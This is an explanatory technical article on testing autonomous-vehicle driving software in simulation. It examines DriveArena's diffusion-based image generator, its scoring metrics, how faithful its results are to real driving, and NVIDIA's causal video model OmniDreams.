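# Generative simulators for testing autonomous vehicles, and how far their results carry over to the road

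## Why driving software is tested in simulation, and what a simulator must get right

A driving simulator for autonomous vehicles feeds simulated sensor data to driving software and computes where the car goes in response. The software being tested, called the driving policy, turns camera images and other sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. The car it controls is called the ego vehicle. For a long time, artists and programmers built the simulated streets by hand in game engines. Two newer methods start from recordings of real roads. A generative simulator produces images with a model trained on driving video and guided by a map, object positions and text. One example is DriveArena, presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025. A reconstruction-based simulator rebuilds a recorded drive in 3D and renders it from new viewpoints.

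A developer wants to know whether a car that passes in simulation would also pass on the street, and whether a car that fails has a fault worth fixing. Both methods can make images that look like dashcam footage at a glance, but that resemblance is not enough reason to trust the test on either question.

### Why road miles are not enough

The alternative to simulation is to drive the car on real roads and count what goes wrong. This works for injuries and minor crashes but mostly not for deaths, because they are so rare per mile. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US policy research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate is no higher than that.

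Their calculation treats each mile as an independent trial. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, and R = 1 − F the chance of getting through it without one. A fleet then has a chance of Rⁿ of driving n miles with no death at all. If F is the human rate, that chance shrinks as the miles add up. Once it has shrunk to 5%, a clean record is hard to put down to luck, and a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the fleet's true rate is no higher than F. Writing C for the confidence level and solving Rⁿ = 1 − C for n gives

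n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years without a death, or roughly 275 million miles, to show that their death rate is below the human rate. A single death would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes far more driving, because a tester has to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries require much less driving because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury are enough to show a lower rate.

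Fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the RAND figure. It reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the areas where it operates, but considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The arithmetic also requires F to stay fixed while the miles accumulate, however large the fleet. But Waymo's total pools many software releases, and the company judges each new release by other methods before deploying it.

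Part of Waymo's evidence on deaths already comes from simulation, so it is only as reliable as the simulator. Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

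The reasons for simulation are ethical as well as statistical. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a mapping of 235 studies, points out that road testing exposes other road users to the failures the tester hopes to find. A simulator can repeat a scene in which a child runs into the road a thousand times without endangering anyone.

### Modular and end-to-end software

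How much a simulator has to get right depends on what the driving software takes as input. In a modular system, separate programs find the objects and lanes, estimate where the car is, plan a path and steer. In an end-to-end system, a learned network does some or all of this, going directly from sensor data to a driving decision.

In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built modular and end-to-end driving systems to try out the open-source simulator of the same name. In the modular system, a neural network labelled every pixel as road, sidewalk, lane marking, moving object or something else. A rule-based planner switched between five states, such as "road-following" and "hazard-stop", and chose points for the car to aim at. A controller then steered towards those points. One of the end-to-end systems was a single network trained on about 14 hours of recorded driving. It took the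 front camera image and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection", and output steering, throttle and brake.

More recent end-to-end policies usually plan a path a few seconds ahead and leave acceleration and braking to a controller. Two of them, UniAD and VAD, both published in 2023, appear often in simulator research. UniAD links perception, prediction and planning in one network and trains them together to improve the final plan. VAD does a similar job but describes the scene more compactly, with lines and outlines instead of a dense grid.

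A tester who cares only about planning in a modular system can skip the images and give the planner a list of objects with their positions. An end-to-end policy can't be tested this way because it drives from images, and flaws in them can directly affect its steering. The quality of simulated images, once a side issue, has therefore become central.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Testers can evaluate an end-to-end policy on real images by replaying a recorded drive. The policy receives the recorded images and proposes a plan, which the testers score. This is called an open-loop test because the plan doesn't affect the car, which follows the path the human driver took. Much of this work has used nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 drives, each twenty seconds long, recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras, radar and a laser scanner.

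In a closed-loop test, the software's plan moves the car, and the next images show the view from its new position. This calls for a simulator, because a recording contains only views from where the car was driven.

Open-loop tests can miss failures on ordinary right-angle turns. The benchmark *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six published end-to-end policies on turns in three closed-loop simulators reconstructed from real drives. Four of the six also have scores on NAVSIM, a popular test that judges a four-second plan made from one recorded moment. Under a strict rule, 86–95% of those four policies' plans for turns succeed on NAVSIM. When the cars had to follow the plans in closed loop, the six policies passed an average of 36% of the turns, even under a more lenient rule. Other traffic had little to do with the failures; most often, the car left the road or hit something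 standing beside it.

Two runs of the same policy can reach a junction with nearly the same position, heading and speed, but in one the policy corrects a slight heading error, and in the other the error grows until the car leaves the road. To check that heading was the cause, Gao and colleagues chose turns that three policies normally passed and rotated the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry. Rotating it in the harmful direction, which differed between policies, made them fail between a fifth and a third of those turns. Shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect. The researchers also chose turns that had failed and rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. This rescued about half of those turns, while the same rotation in a random direction rescued hardly any.

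A replayed recording cannot expose this weakness, because a human kept the recorded car on its line and the heading error never arises. Training has the same gap, since most end-to-end policies learn by imitating human drivers, whose data contains few examples of getting back on course. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a car drifts slightly from the centre of its lane, small errors accumulate, and it eventually leaves the drivable area.

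Open-loop scores are still informative. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), NAVSIM scores correlated at 0.90 with closed-loop scores on Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in CARLA. An open-loop test that takes little compute may therefore rank policies fairly well, yet reveal little about whether any of them can get round a corner. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop tests can also penalize a plan that differs from the human driver's but is just as safe. The same survey cautions that closed-loop results depend on the simulator's physics and on details of the controller, which don't affect open-loop results.

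### The six parts of a test

"Simulated" and "real" are poor labels for a whole experiment, because most experiments mix them. Lambertenghi and colleagues split a test into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated:

- scenario: the road itself, with its weather and light
- other road users: vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and how they behave
- perception: the sensors and the data they deliver to the driving software
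- localization: the estimate of where the ego vehicle is and how it is moving
- actuation: steering, brakes and throttle, and the way the car's body responds
- computing hardware: the machine that runs the driving software

Engineers can connect a car's actual onboard computer to simulated cameras, which is called hardware-in-the-loop testing, or have a real car drive around an empty track and react to virtual traffic. Tests can also combine simulation with recordings. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the ego vehicle drives in closed loop on simulated images while the other road users repeat their recorded paths. Their motion is therefore realistic, but they can't respond to the ego vehicle.

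The parts of a simulator that don't produce images can change a result as much as the images do. Gao and colleagues trained their own policy for the turning test, then replaced the controller that follows the policy's plans in one simulator with the type used in another. The policy passed only half as many turns, even though the network and the junctions were the same. The controller is part of actuation, so better images would not have prevented the drop.

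### The sim-to-real gap and its two harms

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the matching real situation. It can arise in any of the six parts, and it harms testing in two ways.

False confidence arises when the simulated world is easier to drive in than the real one, which can hide faults in the software. In the first version of CARLA, pedestrians tried to avoid vehicles, and cars obeyed traffic lights and speed limits. A driving policy that does well under those conditions may still fail when a pedestrian is careless.

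False alarms are failures in simulation that would not happen on the road. For example, a replayed car may hit the back of an ego vehicle that brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, whereas a real driver would have slowed down. False confidence is more dangerous because it can put a faulty car on public roads. But false alarms also do harm, because engineers spend time on quirks of the simulator and may end up tuning the driving software to suit them.

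It can be hard to tell from simulation alone whether a failure reveals a real flaw in the driving policy or comes from the simulator. Gao and colleagues have decent grounds for attributing the failed turns to the policies, because the recorded human drive passes 88–100% of the turns when replayed in the same simulators, and their checks ruled out rendering flaws, late turn commands and inaccurate routes. However, the controller swap shows that any pass rate depends partly on the test set-up. A paired test, with the same policy taking the same junctions in a real car, would settle the question, but the study did not include one.

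A simulator must reach the same verdict on driving software as a test on the road would, and visual realism is useful only if it helps achieve that. Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a real camera recording with a similar simulation and identify differences in the overall look of the image, the vehicle models, the road markings and the depiction of road users. They add that the effect of these differences on driving behaviour and test results needs separate investigation. A driving policy may be unaffected by some flaws that people can see, yet affected by others that they would never notice.

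### Simulators drawn by hand

CARLA has been the standard research simulator of the older kind. Dosovitskiy and colleagues built it on Unreal Engine 4, a commercial game engine, and digital artists made its contents from scratch, using simple shapes and lightweight textures to keep rendering fast. The first release had 40 buildings, 16 vehicle models, 50 pedestrians and two towns, with 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of road, which could be shown under 18 combinations of lighting and weather. A tester can stage and repeat any situation, and can get the exact position of every object from the program.

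CARLA's unrealistic images became a problem as policies began to drive from camera input. A policy trained on real footage sees images in CARLA unlike any in its training data, so if it crashes, the rendering may be at fault. A policy trained in CARLA can overfit to the simulator's game-engine images and small set of scripted scenes, which is why Gao and colleagues left CARLA benchmarks out of their comparison. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier policies such as VAD for having either no closed-loop results or results only from a simulator that is not photorealistic. It is harder to say how much of the problem comes from the images and how much from the scarcity of scenes.

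Generating images with a model trained on real recordings aims directly at realism, but it loses a game engine's guarantee that the image matches the specified scene. In CARLA, if the program places a cyclist at the kerb, the renderer draws one there. A generative model produces images that usually fit such an instruction, but when one doesn't, the policy reacts to a different street from the one the tester uses to score it.

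## How DriveArena works and what its own tests show

DriveArena (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) divides a simulation between two programs. The Traffic Manager keeps the map and moves the vehicles, and World Dreamer generates the pictures that the ego vehicle's cameras would take. The Traffic Manager alone determines whether the ego vehicle has crashed or left the road. But the driving policy steers using only World Dreamer's pictures, so a kerb drawn half a metre out of place could send the car off the road.

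### One cycle of the simulation

The Traffic Manager builds on LimSim, an existing traffic simulator, and reads its road networks from OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world that volunteers maintain. It moves the traffic forward in steps of a tenth of a second. The policies plan only twice a second, so the images and the plan change on every fifth step. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *DRIVEARENA*, the preprint of the same paper, give the sequence in most detail:

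1. The Traffic Manager sends World Dreamer the current layout, meaning the roads around the ego vehicle and the positions of the other vehicles.
2. World Dreamer generates a picture for each of the six cameras, 224 × 400 pixels in size. Another program enlarges the pictures to 900 × 1600, the size of the nuScenes images on which the policies trained.
3. The policy takes in the six pictures and plans a path of six points over the next three seconds, one point every half second.
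4. The Traffic Manager fills in the path between the points and moves the ego vehicle along it, while the other vehicles respond.
5. Half a second later, the Traffic Manager sends out the new layout and the cycle begins again.

The car therefore follows only the first half second of each plan before a new one replaces it. At 36 km/h, it travels 5 metres between sets of pictures. A full route takes about two minutes, or 240 cycles, but a run ends early if the car hits another road user or leaves the road.

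The other vehicles react to the ego vehicle, unlike cars in a replayed recording. One planner makes decisions for all of them jointly and makes some more cooperative than others. Some world models predict traffic movement and images together. Yang and colleagues preferred explicit rules for the traffic because rules can produce a wider range of rare and dangerous situations, and because collisions are easy to detect when the program knows every vehicle's position.

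DriveArena also has an open-loop mode, in which the Traffic Manager drives the ego vehicle and DriveArena only records and scores the policy's plans. The Traffic Manager, World Dreamer and the policy exchange data over a network, so a tester can replace any of them without rewriting the others. This should make it easy to find which part causes a failure by changing one at a time.

### How World Dreamer generates a street

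World Dreamer is a diffusion model, a network that produces images by removing noise in many small steps. Yang and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion v1.5, a general text-to-image model. It works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which saves a lot of computation. For a 224 × 400 pixel image, the latent is a grid of 28 × 50 cells with four numbers in each. A decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

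Training begins with the latent of a real image, x₀, and mixes it with random noise, ε. Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, whose own simulator uses the same base model, write the mixture at step t in a form equivalent to

x_t = α_t · x₀ + σ_t · ε, with α_t² + σ_t² = 1.

When t is small, the mixture is nearly all image, and when t is large, it is nearly all noise. The network, ε_θ, receives the mixture, the step t and a set of conditions c that describe the desired picture, and it predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network to make the average squared error of that prediction as small as possible:

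L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖².

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the image and the program removes part of it. Taking fewer steps is faster but lowers image quality. Geng and colleagues measured this loss with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images that is lower when they are more alike. Cutting DriveArena's generator from 20 steps to 3 raised its FID from 14.2 to 33.0.

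The model learns to follow the layout because, in the training data, the layout helps it predict the noise. The training objective has no separate rule that a car must appear where the layout puts it. Large, common things like the road surface therefore influence training much more than small, distant ones. A car 50 metres ahead is only about ten pixels wide at this resolution, little more than one cell of the latent.

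Most of the engineering in World Dreamer goes into the conditions c. They include a text description of the weather, time of day and street style, an overhead map of the roads, the eight corners of a 3D box around each object, and the position, direction and lens of each camera. MagicDrive, a 2023 generator that Yang and colleagues use as their baseline, takes similar inputs, but its network has to learn how a line on the map should look from each camera.

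To help World Dreamer with that geometry, the program projects the roads and object boxes into each camera's view and draws them as outlines. A point X on a lane line, for example, has the image coordinates K(RX + T), where R and T are the camera's rotation and translation and K is its lens matrix. Dividing by depth gives the pixel position. The outlines enter the diffusion model through ControlNet, a method that attaches a second, trainable encoder to an existing image model. Yang and colleagues trained only the parts added to Stable Diffusion, using 700 nuScenes drives.

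DriveArena tested MagicDrive and World Dreamer on a CARLA town with wider roads and tighter curves than nuScenes usually contains. In the published example, MagicDrive adds pavement where there should be none and misses the curve, whereas World Dreamer follows the road. World Dreamer also produced coherent images for three scenes from Pittsburgh and Las Vegas, cities absent from its training data. These are selected examples, so a tester can't use them to estimate how often a lane on an unfamiliar road ends up in the wrong place.

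The six pictures must also be consistent with one another. A car that crosses the edge of the front camera's view should continue in the next camera's view with the same colour and shape. World Dreamer uses cross-view attention, which lets the network use features from the other views while it generates each one.

Keeping the pictures consistent over time is harder. World Dreamer uses its previous pictures as a reference for the next ones. CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions, condenses them into features that describe their content. The diffusion model receives these features and the ego vehicle's movement since the reference pictures. The reference was a real frame from at most half a second earlier during training, but in a simulation it is the model's own last output. This lets a run go on indefinitely, but a mistake in one picture can carry over into the next, and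 the model was not trained to correct its own mistakes.

The reference image also affects things the layout doesn't specify. In one demonstration, Yang and colleagues generated scenes for three new road layouts, using a reference photograph of a street with a corridor crossing overhead. The corridor reappeared in two of the scenes but not in the third, where the road curved. They present this as a strength, since the model adapts to the road, but it also means that the tester doesn't control what appears around the road. The layout covers only four kinds of road feature and the ten object types of the nuScenes detection task, so it doesn't include traffic lights. If a light appears in the generated image, its colour may not match what the traffic is doing.

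World Dreamer stores no 3D model of the street, so a building or parked car may change shape as the ego vehicle passes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their generator is weaker at strict geometric consistency than simulators that reconstruct the scene in 3D. In the preprint, they also list long running times and consistency between frames among the unsolved problems. Later video world models such as *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) are designed for faster closed-loop generation.

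### How DriveArena scores a drive

The main score comes from NAVSIM, the open-loop test that judges four-second plans. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, called it the PDM Score, or PDMS, after a rule-based planner that chooses between paths in much the same way. It has five ingredients, each between 0 and 1:

- no collisions (NC): 0 for hitting another road user, 0.5 for hitting a static object, otherwise 1
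- drivable area compliance (DAC): 0 if the car leaves the road, otherwise 1
- ego progress (EP): progress along the route as a share of what a reference planner could safely achieve
- time to collision (TTC): 0 if the car would at any point be too close to a collision if it held its speed and heading, otherwise 1
- comfort (C): a check that acceleration, and how abruptly it changes, stay within limits

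With the standard weights, the score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

A safe and comfortable plan that achieves 80% of the reference progress gets a score of (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 0.92. If the same plan leaves too little time before a possible collision, it gets 0.5. If it takes the car off the road, it gets 0, regardless of the rest. Traffic lights and stop signs do not affect the score.

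DriveArena calculates two parts of PDMS differently from NAVSIM. It counts every collision, so a background car that runs into the ego vehicle can lower the policy's score. NAVSIM ignores some collisions in which the ego vehicle is not at fault, for example because it is standing still. DriveArena also measures progress against the Traffic Manager's planner. PDMS figures from DriveArena and NAVSIM are therefore not directly comparable.

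The program calculates PDMS for each moment and then averages the results. Putting average component scores into the formula gives a different answer, and *S2Planner* (2026) explicitly warns against doing so. For VAD, one of the two end-to-end policies in DriveArena's tests, the average component scores on real nuScenes images would give 0.718, but the actual PDMS is 0.740. The two figures differ because bad values tend to occur at the same moments.

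An average over moments has an obvious weakness in closed loop. A car that drives well for fifteen seconds and then crashes has thirty planning moments behind it, and nearly all of them are good. DriveArena therefore multiplies PDMS by route completion, the share of the route's length that the car covered, to obtain the Arena Driving Score:

Arena Driving Score = route completion × PDMS.

UniAD, the other policy, had a PDMS of 0.7615 on the first Singapore route, which alone would suggest fairly good driving, but it covered only 16.84% of the route. Its Arena Driving Score was therefore 0.7615 × 0.1684 = 0.128.

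Seven of the eight printed scores fit the formula. The exception is UniAD's score on the second Singapore route, where a PDMS of 0.7215 and a route completion of 0.169 multiply to 0.122, but the paper reports 0.0875. The preprint has the same three numbers and uses 0.0875 in its average. The route completion may be the error, because 0.0875 divided by 0.7215 is 0.121, the completion printed for the second Boston route. If so, UniAD's average completion would be 12.5% instead of the reported 13.7%. If the score is wrong instead, UniAD's average Arena Driving Score would rise from 0.086 to 0.095. Neither correction would change the overall findings.

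### What UniAD recognizes in the generated images

Yang and colleagues measured how much the generated images differ from real ones by running UniAD on both. They generated new images for the 150 validation drives in nuScenes, using the recorded positions of roads and objects. Because UniAD detects objects and maps the road before it plans, they could check each stage separately.

Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well UniAD finds objects, on a scale from 0 to 100 that accounts for both objects it misses and objects it reports that aren't there. The road score is the overlap between the area UniAD marks as drivable and the true drivable area. The planning error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's.

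| Images given to UniAD | Object detection (mAP) | Drivable area (% overlap) | Planning error | Collision rate of plans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Real | 37.98 | 69.14 | 1.05 m | 0.29% |
| Real, at reduced resolution | 31.20 | 65.83 | 1.18 m | 0.34% |
| World Dreamer | 16.06 | 59.37 | 1.18 m | 0.24% |
| MagicDrive | 12.92 | 51.46 | 1.22 m | 0.35% |

World Dreamer beats MagicDrive in every column, but its detection score is less than half the score on real images. Resolution explains part of the loss. When Yang and colleagues shrank the real images by a factor of four and enlarged them again, the detection score fell from 37.98 to 31.20. The remaining fall to 16.06 must have other causes. Some objects may be missing or misplaced, while others may be in the right place but drawn in a way that UniAD doesn't recognize, and the score doesn't separate these cases. The overlap score for the road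 falls much less, to about 90% of its value on the reduced real images.

The planning results look much better. The planning error on generated images equals the error on reduced real images, and the collision rate is lower than on the originals. Yang and colleagues take results like these as support for using World Dreamer as a reliable simulator. However, these measures probably depend only weakly on the images, since a policy is unlikely to plan more safely when it recognizes fewer than half as many objects. The collision rates are also low enough that the difference could be due to chance. One second ahead, they are 0.10% on real images and 0.02% on generated ones, a difference of a handful of frames in a validation set of about 6,000.

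PDMS shows the same pattern. UniAD scores 0.910 on the real drives and 0.902 on the generated versions, a drop of less than 1%. VAD's score rises slightly, from 0.740 to 0.744. Yang and colleagues offer two explanations: the high quality of the generated images and UniAD's reliance on information about its own motion. The second could account for the result even if the images were poor.

### Planning from the car's own motion

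A policy usually receives the car's ego status, meaning its speed, acceleration and rate or angle of turn, alongside the images. Ego status is useful for driving, but in an open-loop test it can also reveal much of the answer, because a car that has been going straight at 40 km/h will usually still be doing so three seconds later. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead.

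A small network with no camera input, given only the ego status and a driving command, produced plans that were on average 0.35 metres from the human path, against 0.37 metres for VAD. Replacing all of VAD's camera images with blank ones reduced its object detection to zero but raised its planning error only to 0.46 metres. Leaving the images unchanged but giving VAD half the car's actual speed raised the error to 3.19 metres.

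The blank images raised the share of plans that crossed the edge of the road from 2.5% to 3.7%, and the collision rate rose too. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with a version of VAD that had no ego status, blank images increased its planning error from 1.25 to 4.33 metres. VAD can therefore use its cameras, but on mostly simple drives it has little need of them when it is also given data on the car's motion.

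This weakens DriveArena's planning result considerably, though the argument is less direct for UniAD than for VAD. Li and colleagues ran the blank-image test only on VAD, using a version that feeds ego status straight into its planner. The official UniAD uses ego status earlier, when it combines the camera images into a view from above. When they removed it there, UniAD's planning error rose from 0.66 to 1.03 metres, though they used a different implementation from DriveArena's. The increase shows that UniAD benefits from ego status, but it doesn't establish how UniAD would plan without images.

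Yang and colleagues could settle the matter by also reporting UniAD's PDMS on blank images. If it stayed near 0.9, the small drop on generated images would be almost no evidence that they are realistic. If it fell to 0.5, the small drop would be much stronger evidence. Harder scenes would also help. Dauner and colleagues scored a driver that kept its speed and heading constant, and on the unfiltered recordings it had a PDMS of 79%, against 91% for humans. After they removed the easy scenes and those with faulty labels, its score fell to 22% and the human score rose to 95%.

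For now, the detection scores are the more informative part of the fidelity test, because UniAD has to find the objects in the images. They suggest that generated pictures differ substantially from real ones. World Dreamer, UniAD and VAD were all trained on nuScenes, so even a close match would show only that the generator reproduces the look of those recordings. Results might differ for other cameras or cities.

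### What happened on the four routes

Yang and colleagues then switched from recorded drives to four routes of their own, two in Singapore and two in Boston. They ran the public versions of UniAD and VAD, without further training, in both open and closed loop.

| Test | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---:|---:|
| PDMS, real nuScenes images | 0.910 | 0.740 |
| PDMS, generated images of the same drives | 0.902 | 0.744 |
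| PDMS, new routes, open loop | 0.636 | 0.683 |
| PDMS, new routes, closed loop | 0.667 | 0.534 |
| Average route completion, closed loop | 13.7% | 4.6% |

UniAD's score falls from 0.902 on the generated nuScenes drives to 0.636 on the new routes, although World Dreamer made the images for both. The new roads and traffic could each make planning harder. The images may also be worse, because the generator has to draw layouts that differ from its training data. The experiment doesn't test these factors separately, so the drop can't measure the effect of any one of them.

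On the new routes, VAD scores higher than UniAD in open loop but lower in closed loop. Yang and colleagues conclude that open-loop tests are a poor guide to real ability. The reversal gives some support to this, but VAD's open-loop lead of 0.047 is small compared with the spread of the scores, 0.12 for VAD and 0.08 for UniAD. UniAD's closed-loop lead is more consistent, since its lowest completion on any of the four routes, 9.1%, exceeds VAD's highest, 6.0%.

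Ego status, which includes the car's speed and rate of turn, may contribute to the difference between the open-loop and closed-loop results. In open loop, the Traffic Manager keeps the car on a sensible course, so ego status gives the policy a good hint about what to do next. In closed loop, ego status depends on the policy's own driving, so a policy that begins a turn too late will receive the ego status of a car that is still going nearly straight.

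UniAD's closed-loop PDMS of 0.667 is slightly higher than its open-loop score, but this does not necessarily mean that it coped well with being in control, because the two averages cover different stretches of road. Open-loop runs continue through the turns because the Traffic Manager is driving. The closed-loop runs mostly ended at the first turning junction, so their averages come largely from the easier, straight section before it. Even with that advantage, VAD scored 0.149 lower in closed loop than in open loop.

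No policy completed even a fifth of any route. Yang and colleagues describe the results in the preprint as preliminary because they come from only four routes. They report only one result for each policy on each route. A diffusion model starts from random noise, so a second run could produce different images and might end at a different point on the route. The published figures don't show how much this affects the results.

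### Did the policy fail, or the simulator?

There are good reasons to suspect the policies. In the turning study by Gao and colleagues, end-to-end policies also failed most turns in simulators built from real recordings. Two of the failures that Yang and colleagues illustrate look similar. UniAD detected the road's shape roughly correctly but drove onto the central reservation in one case and failed to complete a right turn in the other.

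Both policies also struggle in simulators that don't generate their images with a diffusion model. *PerlAD* (2026) lists their success rates on the CARLA benchmark Bench2Drive as 16.4% for UniAD and 15.0% for VAD. In *DriveE2E*, as in DriveArena, VAD does best in open loop and UniAD in closed loop, so DriveArena plausibly picked up a real difference between them. However, UniAD's success rate in DriveE2E is 47%, so its very poor performance in DriveArena is not a fixed property of the policy. The tasks differ too much to attribute the remaining gap to World Dreamer.

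The reasons to doubt the simulator are the detection scores and the lack of a stable 3D scene. When the car turns at a junction, its view changes quickly and new parts of the street keep appearing. A kerb that shifts slightly between frames could make the planned path wrong there but be harmless on a straight road.

*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this by testing several generative models with the same established policies. It uses DriveArena's two closed-loop measures, route completion and the Arena Driving Score. The car collided or drifted off the road with almost all the models, including models whose images scored well in open loop. Realistic-looking images evidently don't guarantee a usable closed-loop test. But if the same policy fails with every generator, the policy itself may be at fault, so the comparison needs a version of the task with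 trustworthy images.

Geng and colleagues provide a partial counterexample. Their simulator's image generator is also based on Stable Diffusion v1.5, and they also tested UniAD and VAD. They first replayed recorded traffic around the ego vehicle, then ran the same segment again with one vehicle on a path chosen to provoke a collision. The policies' scores and completion rates were much higher in the first run, so generated images of this type do not make closed-loop driving impossible. The comparison is limited because the segments come from recorded traffic and the image generator and traffic simulator are different.

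A proper control would keep the policy, the junction and the controller the same and change only the images. Yang and colleagues could do part of this with nuScenes alone, by taking the recorded turns from their fidelity test and comparing the plans that a version of UniAD without ego status makes from the real and generated images. If the plans diverged as the car entered the junction, the images would be a likely cause of the failures. If UniAD planned the same poor turn from the real images, the policy would be the more likely cause.

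That would still be an open-loop test. To see whether small differences build up, a tester could run the same junction in a reconstruction-based simulator, after checking that the recorded human path passes there. If the policy succeeded in the reconstruction but failed in DriveArena, with identical traffic and the same controller, that would suggest World Dreamer was the cause. If it failed in both, the policy would be the more likely cause, though the two simulators might share a flaw. It would also help to repeat the DriveArena runs with different random noise, because a policy that passes a turn with one set of images and fails with another is reacting to image differences the tester didn't intend.

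In the preprint, Yang and colleagues planned to study how World Dreamer's consistency over time and the policy's ability together affect the final score. The 2025 version adds VAD and the test with reduced resolution, but no experiment that separates their effects. It also does not compare simulated driving on any of the four routes with driving on the road. This comparison is possible in principle, since the Singapore and Boston maps represent real districts and a test car with the same cameras could take the same turns.

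## Generating the world with video models

World Dreamer generates still pictures, in which a pedestrian stepping off the kerb can look much like one standing there. Newer simulators use a video world model, a network that predicts the next camera frames from earlier frames and the car's movement.

Hu, Russell and colleagues at the British driving-software company Wayve described an early video model for driving in *GAIA-1* (2023). They converted video, text and driving actions into tokens and trained a network to predict the next token, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text. A model like this can make a convincing clip but still be too slow for a closed-loop test, in which the policy has to wait for its images. *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, published in June 2026, describes a model designed for closed-loop tests. NVIDIA also released the code and the trained model, so outsiders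 can examine it more closely than most company simulators.

### What OmniDreams works from

OmniDreams does the job that World Dreamer does in DriveArena. A separate program, AlpaSim, keeps track of the road, the ego vehicle and the other road users, and a policy such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo plans the path. OmniDreams generates the camera frames from four inputs:

- first frame: a single camera image that sets the look of the street at the start
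- text: a description of the weather, light and time of day
- rendered map: lane lines, crosswalks, poles and signs drawn from the camera's position, with a 3D box for each road user, shaded to show which way it faces
- memory: data from the frames it has already generated

The policy's decisions reach OmniDreams through the map. If the car turns left, AlpaSim redraws the lanes and boxes from the new position, and the network generates a street to match. Unlike DriveArena's layout, the map marks the position of traffic lights, but in NVIDIA's published example, signs and signals are plain grey, so the colour of a light apparently has to come from the other inputs.

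### Generating a few frames at a time

General video models usually generate a clip as a whole, so each frame can depend on later frames as well as earlier ones. Such a model is bidirectional. It doesn't suit a closed-loop test, because the later frames depend on decisions that the policy hasn't made yet. OmniDreams is causal, meaning that new frames depend only on the past and the current inputs. If xⁱ is the i-th compressed frame, the model splits the probability of a video into steps:

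p(x¹, …, xᵀ) = p(x¹) · p(x² | x¹) · … · p(xᵀ | x¹, …, xᵀ⁻¹).

In practice, it generates several frames at each step. The single-camera version generates 8, and the four-camera version generates 16 for each camera.

The network connects new frames to old ones through attention. For each patch of an image, it computes a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. It compares each patch in a new frame with the keys of earlier patches, then averages their values, giving the best matches the most weight. A stretch of kerb can then take its colour and shape from the same kerb an instant earlier. In a causal model, new frames can't alter old ones, so the keys and values of old frames never need recalculating. OmniDreams stores them in a key-value cache, which saves a lot of computation.

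The cache covers only the last 24 frames (0.8 seconds) in the single-camera version and the last 32 frames (about 1.1 seconds) in the four-camera version. The first frame of the run also stays in memory throughout. Other details from before that window can persist only if later frames carry them forward. If a parked van disappears behind a bus for two seconds, the map still contains its box, so a van should reappear in the right place, but the cache no longer holds a view of the van's colour or the lettering on its side.

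### Training for speed and for imperfect input

NVIDIA started from Cosmos-Predict 2.5, its general video model, and trained it further on about 21,000 hours of driving in 15 countries. The model learned how driving video looks and moves from about 16,600 of those hours. It learned to follow a map from the other 4,944 hours, which came with accurate maps and object boxes. By comparison, World Dreamer was trained on 700 nuScenes drives, which add up to less than four hours.

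As in other diffusion models, training mixes a real video x with noise ε:

x_t = (1 − t) · x + t · ε, with t between 0 (clean) and 1 (pure noise).

The network u learns to predict the difference ε − x, which gives the direction back to the clean video. A bidirectional model normally applies the same t to a whole clip. To make the model causal, NVIDIA used Diffusion Forcing, a method that draws a separate noise level tᵢ for each frame:

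L = E Σᵢ ‖u(xⁱ at noise level tᵢ, given the earlier frames) − (εⁱ − xⁱ)‖².

The network therefore trains on every combination of clean and noisy frames, including the one it is given in a simulation, where the earlier frames are clean and the next one is pure noise.

But the earlier frames in this training are real frames with random noise added. In a simulation, they are the model's own output, which has different kinds of flaws, such as a lane line that is too faint or a van that is too long. World Dreamer has the same mismatch between training and simulation. NVIDIA's remedy is Self Forcing, a second training method in which the model generates a whole clip as it would in a simulation, building each block of frames on those it has already generated.

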